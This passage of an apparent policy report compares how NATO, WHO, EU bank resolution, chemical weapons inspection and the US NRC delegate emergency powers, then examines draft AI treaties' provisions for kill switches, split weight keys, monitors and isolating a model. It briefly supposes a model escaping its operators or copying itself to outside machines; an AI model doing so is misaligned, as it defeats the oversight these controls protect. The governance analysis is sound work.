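Bennett and Panahov took their precedent from Kosovo, where Yugoslav forces were fighting ethnic Albanian rebels and driving civilians from their homes. On 30 January 1999 the Council authorized Secretary General Javier Solana to order air strikes on Yugoslavia if he judged them necessary, without another Council decision. In March it allowed him to authorize a wider range of air operations. Solana gave the order on 23 March, and the bombing began the next day, 53 days after the first authorization.

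The Council could have met dozens of times in those weeks, so speed was not its reason for delegating. It said it was trying to create the conditions for "a rapid and successful negotiation on an interim political settlement". A threat of force is more believable when one person can carry it out than when 19 governments must first agree again. The members had their hardest arguments before they gave Solana the power, and a reluctant government such as Greece did not have to vote again when he used it.

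Solana used the authority more slowly than a commander facing a missile would. He ordered the strikes only after the last diplomatic mission to Belgrade had failed and he had consulted all the members at length. The members had delegated the decision to start the campaign, but he did not control it once it began. Member governments kept much of that power. They, above all the United States, Britain and France, reviewed sensitive targets in their own capitals and removed some from the list.

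That makes Kosovo a precedent for giving a civilian official power over the use of force, but a poor one for the Emergency Council. Any government had seven weeks to call Solana and object, while the three-person body would have acted within hours. For an AI project, the case is a better model for slow, serious decisions. A council might authorize its executive to penalize a rival developer if talks failed by a certain date. The rival would then know that it couldn't avoid the penalty just by dividing the members.

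### Why members agreed to some powers and refused others

Lack of time does not explain which decisions NATO's members were willing to delegate. On 19 September 2025, three Russian fighter jets spent 12 minutes in Estonian airspace. NATO had about as little time to decide as it did with the missile over Türkiye, and less than with the drone over Lithuania. Its pilots escorted the jets away. Officials told Jozwiak that permission to shoot is much easier to get for a drone than for a jet with a pilot inside. In Jozwiak's summary, the policing jets "shouldn't really shoot" at crewed Russian planes. Rutte similarly said that NATO must be convinced a plane is a threat before bringing it down.

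The harm a mistake could do better explains why members delegate missile interception but keep the decision to fire from a fighter jet. An interceptor fired in error wastes an expensive weapon and may drop debris, while a fighter pilot who fires in error may kill someone and start a war. National control doesn't fully protect the other members, though. Türkiye acted on its own authority when it shot down a Russian jet in 2015 after a 17-second incursion, but NATO still had to take its side, while urging caution.

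The powers that members have delegated most freely share three features. The task is narrow, since an interceptor crew can destroy a missile but cannot decide how to respond to Iran. The threat comes from outside the alliance, so no member has to authorize action against itself. Instruments can detect the trigger, such as an object on a course toward a member's territory. When the Council was asked for wider powers, to send troops against disguised soldiers, all three features were in doubt because the task could grow into a war, the soldiers might pass for local citizens, and members could argue for days about whether an attack had happened.

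Four or five cases that share the same features can't show how much each feature matters. In Kosovo, the task was broad, there was no measurable trigger, and Yugoslavia had not attacked a member. The Council still delegated the decision to Solana, but it had weeks to watch how he would use it. Close supervision may therefore make up for a broad task, but an emergency doesn't leave time for it.

Specifying the task would be the easiest of these conditions for an AI project to meet. The council could authorize the executive to disconnect a model or stop a transfer of data, and prohibit it from acting against a suspected thief. The trigger would need more care, because people could dispute whether a "loss of control" had occurred. An unapproved transfer of more than a set size from the servers that hold the weights would be a clearer trigger, since a monitor can detect it.

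The powers NATO has given SACEUR in public texts all concern threats from beyond its borders, but an AI project could not count on its threats coming from outside. The model at issue would be the project's own, and it might be running in a member's data center and serving that member's hospitals. A thief might turn out to work for a member's intelligence service. An AI executive would therefore need authority, for which NATO offers no precedent, to act against the interests of one of the governments that appointed it. That government would also sit on the council that reviewed the executive's actions.

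## Officials who act first and answer to members afterwards

Outside defense, several officials can already act against the interests of a government that helped appoint them. The Director-General of the World Health Organization (WHO) can declare an emergency in a country that wants to play it down. A European board can close a failing bank that its home government wants to save, and chemical weapons inspectors can enter one country because another suspects it of cheating. The members of these bodies agreed to give up a vote to approve such decisions, but the powers they kept in exchange vary widely from one body to another.

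The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has no member states, but it is a useful comparison because its five commissioners shared emergency powers until an accident in 1979, after which the chairman took them over.

| Arrangement | Trigger | Who acts | What the others can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| WHO emergency | An extraordinary outbreak that threatens other countries and needs a joint response | Director-General | An affected state can force a committee hearing by disagreeing for 48 hours; nobody can veto |
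| EU bank resolution | A bank is failing, no private rescue is likely, and the public interest requires action | Single Resolution Board | The Commission can object within 24 hours; so can the Council, if the Commission proposes it within 12 |
| Chemical weapons challenge inspection | A request from any member state | Director-General, who sends inspectors | Three quarters of the Executive Council can stop it within 12 hours |
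| NRC emergency powers | An emergency at a nuclear facility | Chairman | Commissioners get notice within a day and a report afterwards; they have no vote |

### One person declares an emergency

The International Health Regulations require countries to report dangerous outbreaks, and they let WHO's Director-General decide whether an outbreak is a "public health emergency of international concern". The European Commission's *Annex to the Proposal for a Council Decision* (2024) reproduces the procedure as WHO's members amended it in 2024. The Director-General first consults the state where the outbreak is happening. If the two agree that it is an emergency, an expert committee advises on what to recommend. If they still disagree after 48 hours, the committee also advises on whether there is an emergency. Its advice does not bind the Director-General, so the affected government can delay a declaration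 but cannot prevent it.

Other members have no vote either. They probably tolerate this because a declaration obliges them to do very little. According to the German Federal Ministry of Health's *Amendments to the International Health Regulations (IHR)*, the Director-General's recommendations were not binding before 2024, and the amendments did not change that. The recommendations also expire after three months unless the Director-General renews them. An order to disconnect an AI model would have to be binding, so the AI project's members would have more reason to insist on a veto.

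In 2014 the Director-General, Margaret Chan, took months to use this power. Guinea reported an Ebola outbreak to WHO in late March. In June Médecins Sans Frontières, a medical charity that was treating many of the patients, warned that the epidemic was out of control. Senior WHO staff discussed a declaration that month but feared the affected governments would see it as a hostile act, according to internal emails that became public in 2015. Chan convened the committee on 6 August and declared an emergency on 8 August. By then WHO had counted more than 1,700 cases and 900 deaths, and the epidemic eventually killed over 11,000 people.

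The committee took about two days of those four and a half months. Chan could have convened it earlier without anyone's consent, so a faster voting rule would not have helped. A lone executive has to work with the same governments that sit on a council, and takes the blame alone if the alarm proves false. WHO had recently faced such blame when critics accused it of exaggerating the 2009 swine flu pandemic.

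In 2022, mpox was spreading in countries that had rarely seen it. The committee met on 23 June and advised Chan's successor, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, against declaring an emergency, and he followed its advice. It met again on 21 July but could not agree, with nine members against a declaration and six in favor. Tedros declared an emergency two days later. Between the first meeting and the declaration, reported cases had risen from about 3,000 to more than 16,000. The committee had no power to stop him, but its first opinion had probably delayed the declaration by a month.

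In May 2026 Tedros decided that an Ebola outbreak was an emergency before the committee had met. The Democratic Republic of the Congo announced the laboratory-confirmed outbreak on 15 May, and Uganda confirmed a case the same day. WHO's outbreak report dates the emergency decision to 16 May, and its formal statement is dated 17 May. WHO's *Epidemic of Ebola Disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026) gives the evidence Tedros had. Congo had only eight laboratory-confirmed cases, but it also had 246 suspected cases and 80 suspected deaths. Two infected travelers with no apparent link to each other had been found in Uganda's capital within 24 hours. Eight of the first 13 samples had tested positive, which suggested that the outbreak was much larger than anyone had measured.

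At a briefing on 20 May, Tedros said that no previous Director-General had declared such an emergency before convening a committee (WHO, 2026). He cited Article 12 and the need for urgent action, and he had consulted both countries' health ministers. The committee had met on 19 May and agreed with him, according to WHO's *First meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee* (2026), so acting first saved two or three days. The haste caused one small error. The statement originally listed a confirmed case in Kinshasa, Congo's capital, but a second test came back negative, and WHO corrected the statement the same day.

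Tedros still waited for the committee before issuing formal recommendations on 22 May, as the regulations require. Until then, countries had only what WHO called "advice". An AI project could divide its emergency powers in the same way. The executive would raise the alarm alone and hear from experts a few days later, before deciding on longer-lasting measures.

The early declaration did not contain the epidemic. By 17 November WHO (2026) had counted more than 11,000 cases and 5,400 deaths. The virus had been spreading undetected before Tedros had a decision to make. "It had a big head start," he told the committee in August, as Xinhua's *DR Congo Ebola outbreak remains global health emergency as cases surge* (2026) reports. Congo's health minister thought infected people stayed in their communities longer because this strain's early symptoms were easy to miss. The strain also had no approved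 vaccine or treatment. Nobody can know how many more people would have died if Tedros had waited.

The 2024 amendments added a higher level of alarm, the "pandemic emergency", for diseases likely to spread widely, overwhelm health systems and disrupt societies. Tedros decided that the 2026 outbreak did not qualify. Negotiators had also considered a lower level, an "early action alert", after complaints that WHO was slow to raise the alarm, but the amended Article 12 does not include it. Devex's *Will new global health rules help make the world safer* notes that a review committee had warned that an intermediate alert would not make governments act on WHO's advice.

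### Selling a bank overnight

European bank resolution is closer to what an AI project would need, because its decisions are binding and often irreversible. Resolution means selling or restructuring a failing bank while its customers can still use their accounts. If depositors learn of it before the work is done, they withdraw their money and the bank collapses sooner. The authorities therefore try to finish while the markets are closed, usually overnight or over a weekend.

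The European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 806/2014* (2014) lets the Single Resolution Board, an EU agency, decide how to resolve a failing bank. The board adopts a resolution scheme in a small executive session after finding that the bank is failing or likely to fail, that no private rescue would work in time, and that resolution is in the public interest. It then sends the scheme to the European Commission, the EU's executive body. According to a summary by the European Parliament, the scheme takes effect within 24 hours unless the Council of the European Union, where national governments sit, objects by simple majority. The Council can object only if the Commission proposes it within the first 12 hours, which can leave the governments as little as 12 hours to vote.

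The Council of the European Union changed its own procedures to meet that deadline. Under its *Decision 2016/228* (2016), governments vote in writing and may work from documents in English only, with translations into the other official languages to follow. At CERN, by contrast, a single member can insist on receiving the papers a week before an urgent session. An AI project that promised its members 12 hours to object would have to remove such rules first, or procedure would take up most of that time.

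The board first used its powers in June 2017. Banco Popular, then one of Spain's largest banks, was losing deposits so quickly that on 6 June the European Central Bank declared it failing or likely to fail. The board had started looking for a buyer a few days earlier, and during the night Santander, another Spanish bank, offered one euro for it. The board sent its scheme for the sale to the Commission shortly after five in the morning on 7 June, and the Commission endorsed it at about half past six. Banco Popular's branches opened as usual that day, but its shareholders and the holders of its riskiest bonds had lost their entire investment.

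The window could have lasted until the early hours of 8 June, but the Commission needed less than an hour and a half. It proposed no objection, so the Council did not vote. The Commission could act this quickly because the board already had a resolution plan for the bank and Commission officials had been following the case. NATO's speed in activating its defense plans in February 2022 also depended on preparation.

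Accounts of the procedure differ on whether the Commission approves a scheme or just declines to object. EU Monitor, a site that tracks European legislation, describes the board as passing its scheme to the Commission "for formal approval", while the Parliament's summary stresses objections. The regulation provides for both, requiring the Commission either to endorse the scheme or to object to its discretionary parts. In June 2024, in a case brought by investors in Banco Popular, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the scheme had no binding effect until the Commission endorsed it. The treaties limit how much discretion an agency such as the board can have, so a politically accountable institution had to take responsibility for the choices. In practice, the board needs the Commission's approval, but it doesn't need the governments' approval as long as they don't object.

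That ruling came seven years after the sale. Courts can award compensation, but by then they could hardly have separated the two banks again. A chance to stop an irreversible decision during the first night protects members much more than a later review does.

(The EU amended the regulation in March 2026. Judging by its title, *Regulation (EU) 2026/808* (2026) concerns early intervention, the conditions for resolution and funding. The deadlines above are those that applied to Banco Popular.)

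### An inspection that nobody has requested

The Chemical Weapons Convention lets any member state demand a "challenge inspection" of any site in another member state. Article IX requires the Director-General of the organization that enforces the convention to process a valid request immediately. The 41-member Executive Council then has 12 hours to stop the inspection, and can do so only if it considers the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the convention's scope. Stopping it takes three quarters of the council's members, or 31 votes. If 11 members abstain or fail to answer, the inspection goes ahead even if the other 30 vote to stop it.

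The suspected state and the state that made the request cannot take part in the vote. An AI project would need a similar rule, since a government whose intelligence service might have stolen the weights should not help decide whether to investigate. The convention does not reduce the number of votes needed when it excludes those two states. If both sit on the Executive Council, then on a literal reading 31 of the remaining 39 members (79%) must object.

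The objection window also adds little delay. The inspectors start preparing as soon as the request is valid, and the Director-General must give the suspected state at least 12 hours' notice before they arrive. The Executive Council can debate in the meantime, but under Article IX its deliberations must not delay the inspection. After the inspectors leave, the council reviews their report and considers whether the request was abusive. It can also consider making the requesting state pay some of the cost. Both states may take part in this review.

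Most of the delay comes from the inspected state. The convention's Verification Annex gives it up to 108 hours after the inspectors arrive in the country to let them into the site. With 12 hours' notice, it can take up to five days to get from warning to entry. Chemical residues may still be detectable after five days, but someone could copy a stolen model to another country within hours and wipe the original. Inspectors looking for an AI model would need to reach the servers much sooner, or collect records that the suspect cannot erase.

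No state is publicly known to have requested a challenge inspection since the convention took effect in 1997. The best-known missed opportunity was in Syria. After a chemical attack on the town of Douma on 7 April 2018, the United States, Britain and France bombed Syrian sites on 14 April. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that the three states should have asked for an inspection instead, and questions the choice of one target. Inspectors working under a separate arrangement for alleged attacks in Syria reached Douma on 21 April, two weeks after the attack.

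The reasons nobody has made a request are probably political, since the voting rule favors the state that makes one. A state that makes an accusation and finds nothing is embarrassed, may reveal what its spies know, and may face a request in return. Article IX also encourages members to try consultation first, with up to ten days for an answer. Some officials and analysts have warned that the procedure will lose its deterrent value if states never use it. Members agreed to the 12-hour rule, but because it has never been used, it is no evidence that a council can assess a request in that time.

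### What five commissioners gave up after Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The five commissioners of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), who normally made decisions together, had to advise the state. Two days later, NRC staff misinterpreted a radiation reading and recommended evacuating people up to ten miles away. Later that morning, the chairman told the governor that evacuation was unnecessary. A presidential commission on the accident wanted to replace the five commissioners with a single administrator. President Jimmy Carter kept the five-member NRC but proposed giving its chairman more power, as the White House's *Reorganization Plan for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1980) explains.

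Section 3 of the White House's *Reorganization Plan No. 1 of 1980* (1980) gives the chairman of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission all of the commission's powers over an emergency at a particular facility. These powers include declaring the emergency, issuing orders, setting specific policies and advising the public. The chairman must follow the commission's policy guidelines, keep the other commissioners informed as far as conditions allow, and give them a "complete and timely report" after the emergency. The other commissioners have no vote on whether an emergency exists or when it ends. According to the White House's *Message of the President*, the commission would instead approve plans for various contingencies in advance.

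The commission opposed the reorganization as a whole. In *Statement of John F. Ahearne*, the chairman at the time presented the commission's view that the plan would cause "friction and distrust" without making nuclear plants safer, though he disagreed with some of its positions. The GAO, Congress's auditor, was more favorable. Its *Reorganization Plan No 1 of 1980* concluded that a stronger chairman would improve daily operations, while a commission was better at deciding policy. The House of Representatives rejected an attempt to block the plan.

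The emergency powers caused friction three decades later, when Chairman Gregory Jaczko used them to run the American response after the earthquake and tsunami of 11 March 2011 wrecked the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan. On 30 March, 19 days after the tsunami, the offices of all four other commissioners said, when congressional staff asked, that Jaczko had not told them he intended to use those powers. In a letter to Congress, published by the NRC, Jaczko replied that the agency's operations center needed "a single responsible official in charge" and had no procedure for being run by a full commission.

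The two sides disagreed about what informing the commission meant. A report by the office of Congressman Edward Markey (2011), for whom Jaczko had once worked, found that Jaczko had kept the commissioners fully informed about events in Japan, and cited NRC guidance that gives the chairman "sole discretion" over when to declare an emergency. Both accounts may be right, since the commissioners could have received regular briefings on the reactors without knowing that the chairman was now exercising their powers.

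It was also unclear whether the powers applied at all, since the NRC does not license Japanese reactors. Jaczko conceded in written answers to Congress (NRC, 2011) that the plan refers to an emergency at "a particular facility". The NRC's inspector general investigated and cleared him of exceeding his authority (Dalton, 2012, *Jaczko Did Not Exceed Authority On Fukushima Accident, Report Concludes*). The powers had been meant for American plants, but the inspector general found his use of them in line with precedent (World Nuclear News, *Jaczko probe concludes*). The inspector general's report did criticize how he treated colleagues, and he had already announced his resignation.

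Congress then tightened the duty to report. Since the 2015 fiscal year, the U.S. Code's *Title 42* has required the chairman to notify the other commissioners and four congressional committees within one day of starting to use emergency powers, and to explain why. The chairman must then report to the committees at least once a week until he gives up the powers, and notify them within a day of doing so. These requirements do not slow the response. Under such a rule, the other commissioners would have known by 12 March 2011 that the chairman had taken over their functions, if that is when he did so.

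The comparison is weaker on trust between members. The commissioners belonged to one government, worked with the same staff and lost no national powers when the chairman took over. The governments in an AI project would be giving emergency authority to someone who might use it on their own territory, so they would probably demand more than a notice.

### What silence counts for

Under an approval rule, an executive's action fails unless enough members approve it in time, whereas with an objection window it stands unless enough members object. The choice matters in an emergency because many governments will not have answered by the deadline, and not answering has the same effect as voting no under the first rule and voting yes under the second. If every government answered at once and both rules needed a simple majority, the choice would hardly matter.

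Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, an inspection goes ahead if members do nothing. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, negotiated a few years later and not yet in force, instead requires 30 of its Executive Council's 51 members to approve an inspection within 96 hours, so a member that does nothing helps the suspected state.

Suppose a 32-member council decides by a simple majority of 17, and 20 of the governments agree about an executive's action. As in the earlier estimate for NATO, each government replies independently, after six hours on average.

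| Deadline | Governments that have replied | Chance that at least 17 of the 20 have replied |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 15% | Almost none |
| 6 hours | 63% | 3% |
| 12 hours | 86% | 72% |
| 24 hours | 98% | Over 99% |

*All figures are illustrative.*

The last column gives the chance that 20 supporters get an action through under an approval rule, or that 20 opponents stop one under an objection window. At 24 hours the majority nearly always succeeds under either rule. At six hours it almost never does, so an approval rule blocks nearly every action and an objection window blocks almost none. A council that gave its members one hour to object would in effect let the executive act unchecked for that hour.

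The exact percentages mean little, because this estimate has the same weaknesses as the earlier one. It still suggests that the European deadlines of 12 and 24 hours are sensible, since they are about the shortest in which most governments could answer. The number of objections needed to block a proposal matters as much as the time allowed. Under NATO's silence procedure, one objection can stop a proposal, so an objection window can leave an executive with very little freedom. The Chemical Weapons Convention, with a threshold of three quarters, is close to the opposite extreme.

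An objection window may also have to close before the action starts, as it does for a bank if the Commission has not yet endorsed the scheme. The AI project's executive could not wait 24 hours to stop a theft that takes two hours. It would have to cut the connection first, and members could then order the connection restored during the objection window. Members could not reverse a public accusation or an act of sabotage in this way.

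Another option is a provisional decision, which takes effect at once but lapses unless the council approves it. None of the four bodies quite does this. WHO's recommendations come closest because they expire after three months, but the Director-General renews them after hearing from the committee, without a vote of the members. He did so in August and November 2026, according to WHO's *Second meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee* (2026) and a later WHO (2026) announcement. Each new set came out two or three days after the previous set expired, so the deadline seems to serve mainly to prompt a review. Even a two-day lapse in an order isolating an AI model that hospitals depend on could matter much more.

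### When the executive does nothing

An objection window opens only when the executive acts. If Chan had declared an emergency in June 2014, governments could have criticized her decision, but she did not, so they had no decision to review. A council that worries only about an overeager executive may end up with an executive who waits too long, especially if the executive expects to be punished for false alarms but not for inaction.

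Some of these bodies let someone else start the process. A single state can request a chemical weapons inspection, and the Director-General must act on it. The European Central Bank can declare a bank failing, which obliges the board to consider resolution. The NRC's 1980 plan lets any employee go directly to the commissioners if a critical safety problem "is not being properly addressed", so the chairman cannot keep bad news from them simply by controlling the staff.

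An AI project could combine these ideas. If a monitor detected an unapproved transfer from the servers that hold the weights, or if a member or senior engineer reported a loss of control, the executive would have an hour to isolate the model or record in writing why it had decided not to. The council would receive that record at once. If the executive did neither within the hour, an automatic cutoff could disconnect the model.

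Such a rule would have put pressure on Chan, who had warnings from her own staff and from doctors in the field. It would have had less effect on Tedros, who decided within about two days of the laboratory results. The delay in his case was in detection, which an AI project would have to speed up by better monitoring its models and servers.

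## What draft AI treaties let an executive do

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), would let the head of a technical body change the treaty's limits on AI training immediately. The change would end after 30 days unless the governing council approved it. WHO, the EU's bank board and the chemical weapons inspectors have no provisional decisions of this kind. MIRI wants governments to stop anyone from building superintelligence, AI much smarter than people at every mental task, until researchers know how to do it safely.

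Two other recent texts go into detail. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) describes a joint project to build AGI, meaning AI that can do essentially all economically useful human work more cheaply than people can. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) considers a project that the US government would run alone. No government has adopted any of the three texts.

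An earlier, much less specific plan came from Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis, who in 2023 proposed a Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC) as the only institution in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. They did not cover the detailed rules for enforcing that monopoly. In *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (2026), Miotti urged governments to act without waiting for another warning shot.

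Close reading can be unfair to these draft treaties. Scher and colleagues call theirs an illustrative example and its numbers guesses. *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a related draft on the website of a book about superintelligence, states that its writers are "not well-versed in international law". Some of the gaps below are probably oversights, but negotiators in a hurry might still copy them.

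### Changing a limit for thirty days

The MIRI draft would halt the development of more capable AI everywhere, possibly for decades, rather than set up a joint project. Any country could join, but an Executive Council initially made up of the United States and China would govern the agreement by consensus. The council would appoint a Director-General to run the Coalition Technical Body, which would track AI chips and check how they are used.

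The draft bans training runs that use more than 10²⁴ FLOP (arithmetic operations) and allows runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP only under supervision. Anyone whose AI chips have more combined computing power than 16 Nvidia H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, must keep those chips in a declared facility. The draft also restricts research that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train.

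Fixed limits like these allow more capable models as training methods improve. Scher and colleagues cite estimates that the computing needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of three each year, and that one invention, the transformer design behind today's language models, cut it about sevenfold. The council could adjust the limits for the yearly trend at its meetings, but it might not have time to meet after a sudden sevenfold drop. The Director-General may therefore change the training limits, the cluster size or the boundaries of restricted research at once if "inaction poses a security risk".

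Suppose a laboratory discovers a way to train models with a tenth of the computing. A run of 10²³ FLOP could then produce a model that used to take 10²⁴, so the Director-General lowers the ban's threshold to 10²³. An American company is halfway through a supervised run of 5 × 10²³ FLOP, which was legal that morning and is now banned.

| Day | What happens | Runs banned above |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The Director-General lowers the limit, and Washington must stop the company's run | 10²³ FLOP |
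| 1–29 | The US and China study the evidence, and either may try to veto the change | 10²³ FLOP, unless a veto succeeds |
| 30, if both approve | The new limit stays | 10²³ FLOP |
| 30, if either refuses or fails to answer | The old limit returns, and the company may resume its run | 10²⁴ FLOP |

Thirty days should be enough for two governments to consider a proposed change, since NATO's 19 governments took ten days even in their bitter dispute over Türkiye. If it lapses, one of the two governments probably wanted it to.

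Thirty days may be too short, however, for an emergency change to the permitted cluster size. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s would need about two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP. The same chips would reach the new limit of 10²³ in about 73 days, so someone with a small, unmonitored cluster could complete a banned run in that time. The Director-General could double the time needed by halving the permitted cluster to eight H100s, but owners would then have to declare or move their machines. The draft gives governments 120 days for this when the treaty begins and sets no deadline for later changes. If governments took 120 days again, the emergency change would lapse 90 days before they finished.

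The clause also uses the word "changes", which could mean raising a limit as well as lowering it. A Director-General might argue that the members urgently needed a better AI system to defend against a rogue one. On the assumptions Scher and colleagues use for small clusters, 100,000 H100s would reach the normal limit in about three hours and could complete a run about 250 times as large in 30 days. The new model would still exist after the old limit returned on day 30. American and Chinese inspectors must approve every supervised run in writing, which would normally prevent such a run, but the Director-General could also raise the threshold at which supervision starts. Such a use of the power would go against the treaty's whole purpose. It would be safer if the Director-General could only tighten the limits.

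Nothing in the draft prevents the Director-General from imposing the same change again on day 31. The Director-General could therefore keep a limit in place for months without the council's approval, unless a member could strike it down.

### One government's veto

It is unclear whether a member can do that before day 30. The draft gives each member of the Executive Council "veto power over decisions by the CTB", the technical body that the Director-General heads and whose functions include the emergency power. In their commentary, Scher and colleagues write that the body's rapid decisions "must survive being vetoed by any Executive Council member". MIRI's *Summary* (May 2026) describes the emergency changes as lasting "up to thirty days", which also allows for an earlier end.

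The wording of the emergency clause, however, suggests that the veto does not apply during the first thirty days. The changes "remain in effect for thirty days", and the veto appears only in the part about what happens afterward. If the veto applied from the start, thirty days would only be a maximum. Lawyers also often treat a specific rule as an exception to a general one.

The commentary probably allows an early veto, and it is hard to imagine either government signing a treaty that didn't. An early veto would make the emergency power much weaker than it first appears. In the example, Washington could veto the new limit on day 1 and let the American company finish its run. The Director-General could act while the council was slow or out of reach, but could not keep a decision in force if one member opposed it.

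The Chemical Weapons Convention excludes the interested government from the vote. That would not work on a council of two, because excluding the United States would leave China to decide alone. The draft allows the council to grow, and a larger council could exclude one member and still have several left, but each new member would have a veto too.

The technical body may share detailed information with the public if the Director-General thinks this may be necessary to reduce the chance of human extinction. Members could object afterwards, but a veto could not undo the disclosure. This power resembles the WHO Director-General's power to raise an alarm.

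### Removing the Director-General

The Executive Council "can recall the Director-General", but the draft does not specify a vote for this. It does require consensus for all "proactive" council decisions. Although it leaves the word undefined, it offers no other voting rule, and dismissing the head of the technical body looks proactive enough. Recall would then need the consent of both the United States and China. Either could keep in office a Director-General whom the other had stopped trusting, at least until the four-year term ran out. (A second term would need both governments' approval.)

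A government's inability to remove an overeager Director-General matters less than it would in most organizations, because the government can still veto what the Director-General does. A Director-General who does too little is a harder problem, because a veto cannot force anyone to lower a limit. If China thought the Director-General was ignoring a dangerous discovery in California, it would need American consent either to replace the Director-General or to have the council lower the limit itself.

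Adding members would make recall even harder. On a council of five, any one member could block the Director-General's recall. No single government can do that under CERN's two-thirds rule.

### Pauses without a time limit

The technical body can also order a pause in a training run, or in a "class of training runs", if monitoring reveals "worrisome AI capabilities or behaviors". The pause lasts until the body considers it safe to resume. If both governments do nothing, a new limit expires after 30 days, but a pause stays in force.

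The Director-General could use this difference to get around the thirty-day rule. Instead of lowering the limit in the example, they could pause every run that used the new training method. The order would affect much the same companies and would never need approval. It would require some evidence from monitoring, and a member could presumably veto it. But while the United States could let a new limit lapse by staying silent, to end the pause it would have to openly veto a safety order in front of China.

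The Director-General has no direct means of enforcing the order. Chips may stay in private hands, and the inspectors at each site can refuse permission before a run starts but have no stated right to stop a run in progress. Scher and colleagues list remote deactivation as a possible method of control, but they would give it to the Executive Council, so both governments would have to agree to use it. If the government hosting a data center refused to carry out a pause, the Director-General could not shut the center down remotely.

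The draft gives the least detail on the most urgent decisions. Because it is designed to prevent dangerous models from being trained, it has no procedure for isolating a model that has escaped its operators or for interrupting the theft of model weights. The closest provision requires operators to power off AI hardware when the technical body cannot verify what the hardware is doing. That might cover a data center that a model had taken over, but the draft sets no deadline for the shutdown.

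### Slow inspections and fast attacks

Some of the draft's other deadlines are fairly short. A government that receives a complaint must acknowledge it within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows ten days for the explanation, and Scher and colleagues think even five may be too long. Once the council orders a challenge inspection, the host must open the site within 24 hours, and in the meantime officials may search people and vehicles leaving it.

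The council must agree unanimously to order the inspection, whereas a chemical weapons inspection goes ahead unless members stop it. China and the United States could each veto an inspection on their own territory. Both would still have their own intelligence services, which the draft relies on heavily.

The draft takes the opposite approach to force, letting any government with "credible evidence" that someone is building superintelligence take Protective Actions, which include sabotaging software, seizing chips and bombing data centers. These actions should be a last resort, necessary and proportionate, and normally follow sanctions and other pressure. In an emergency a government may skip the earlier steps, and it never needs the council's permission. The council reviews the attack afterward. If the attacker were the United States or China, it could presumably block a finding against itself,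 since findings seem to need consensus too.

The Director-General would therefore need two governments' approval to keep a training limit beyond 30 days, while one government could destroy a data center without anyone's approval. Scher and colleagues think no treaty can stop a state from defending itself, and they hope that stating the threat openly will deter cheating and that quick rulings will persuade governments to wait. The arrangement does deny the Director-General coercive power, which fits what NATO's and CERN's members have been willing to delegate. But it lets a single government decide to attack on evidence that may be incomplete, before the other members have a chance to object.

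### What 52 percent of the votes can do

Forethought's proposed project, "Intelsat for AGI", would have nine founding members: the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Votes would be allocated by investment. The United States would hold 52% of the shares and the other eight founders 15% between them. Another 10% would go to countries in good standing, which agree not to train frontier models of their own. Other countries, companies and individuals could buy the remaining 23% in stages, but only countries could vote.

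Most decisions need a simple majority of the votes. The United States would hold a majority, so it could pass or block these decisions alone. Major decisions need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders (six of the nine). To reach two-thirds of the votes, the United States would need almost 15 more percentage points, nearly all that the other founders hold together.

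That check may be weaker than it looks. Forethought gives the United States 52% of the votes in its summary, but does not explain what happens to shares that are unsold or owned by companies. If the project ignored those shares, then before anyone had bought any of the 23%, the United States would hold 52 of the remaining 77 votes, or 67.5%, just over two-thirds. Only the rule about founders would then stop it from making major decisions alone. That rule is in Forethought's main proposal but not in the draft treaty in the appendix, which requires only two-thirds of the votes.

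Forethought's list of major decisions includes deploying a model, releasing its weights and enforcing the project's agreements. It does not include pausing a training run or isolating a model, so the United States could order either one as soon as its representative was reached. Punishing a country that broke the rules would take the larger majority required for major decisions. This arrangement suits an emergency fairly well, except that starting a larger training run is also missing from the list, even though it can usually wait for weeks. The members' main protection in that case would be a safety policy that two-thirds of the votes must approve, and much would depend on its contents.

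Forethought's proposal has a board of governors but names no director-general or other executive. It would hire one or more companies to develop the AI, so a contractor's engineers would probably be the ones acting in the first minutes of a crisis. The proposal does not specify what they could do before the board replied.

### Switches and split weights

Two measures that do not depend on votes are meant to let the other founders stop the United States from seizing the project once it had built AGI. First, half of the project's computing power would be in the United States and half in other founding countries, and the data centers would have "kill switches which leadership from all founding members have access to". Second, if technically feasible, the project would encrypt the model's weights and give each founder a part, so that nobody could decrypt them unless six of the nine founders agreed.

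| Step | Who would have to agree | Could it happen within an hour? |
|---|---|---|
| Shut down data centers with a switch | One founder, on the likelier reading | Yes |
| Pause a run or isolate a model by vote | The United States | Yes, if the board can vote without notice |
| Decrypt the stored weights | Six of nine founders | Unlikely |
| Deploy a model or punish a rule-breaker | Two-thirds of the votes and six founders | Unlikely |

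The phrase about the switches could mean that each founder can use one alone or that all nine must act together. The second reading makes little sense, because the United States would have to help operate a switch intended to restrain it. If one founder is enough, New Zealand alone could shut down the project in minutes, which would be very useful if a model were copying itself to outside machines. But New Zealand could also shut it down by mistake or to win a concession. As an illustration, if each of the nine had a 1% chance of misusing its switch in a given year, the chance that at least one would do so would be about 9%. Forethought does not specify whether a switch would stop every data center or only some, or who could turn them back on.

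In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, Bostrom (2025) prefers that private companies with investors around the world develop AGI, but worries that the US government might seize them. He suggests that each participating country hold a cryptographic key and regularly send signed messages to the data centers, which would keep running only while enough messages arrived. The minimum could be set so that no country could stop the centers alone. With nine countries and a minimum of four messages, at least six would have to go silent to stop them.

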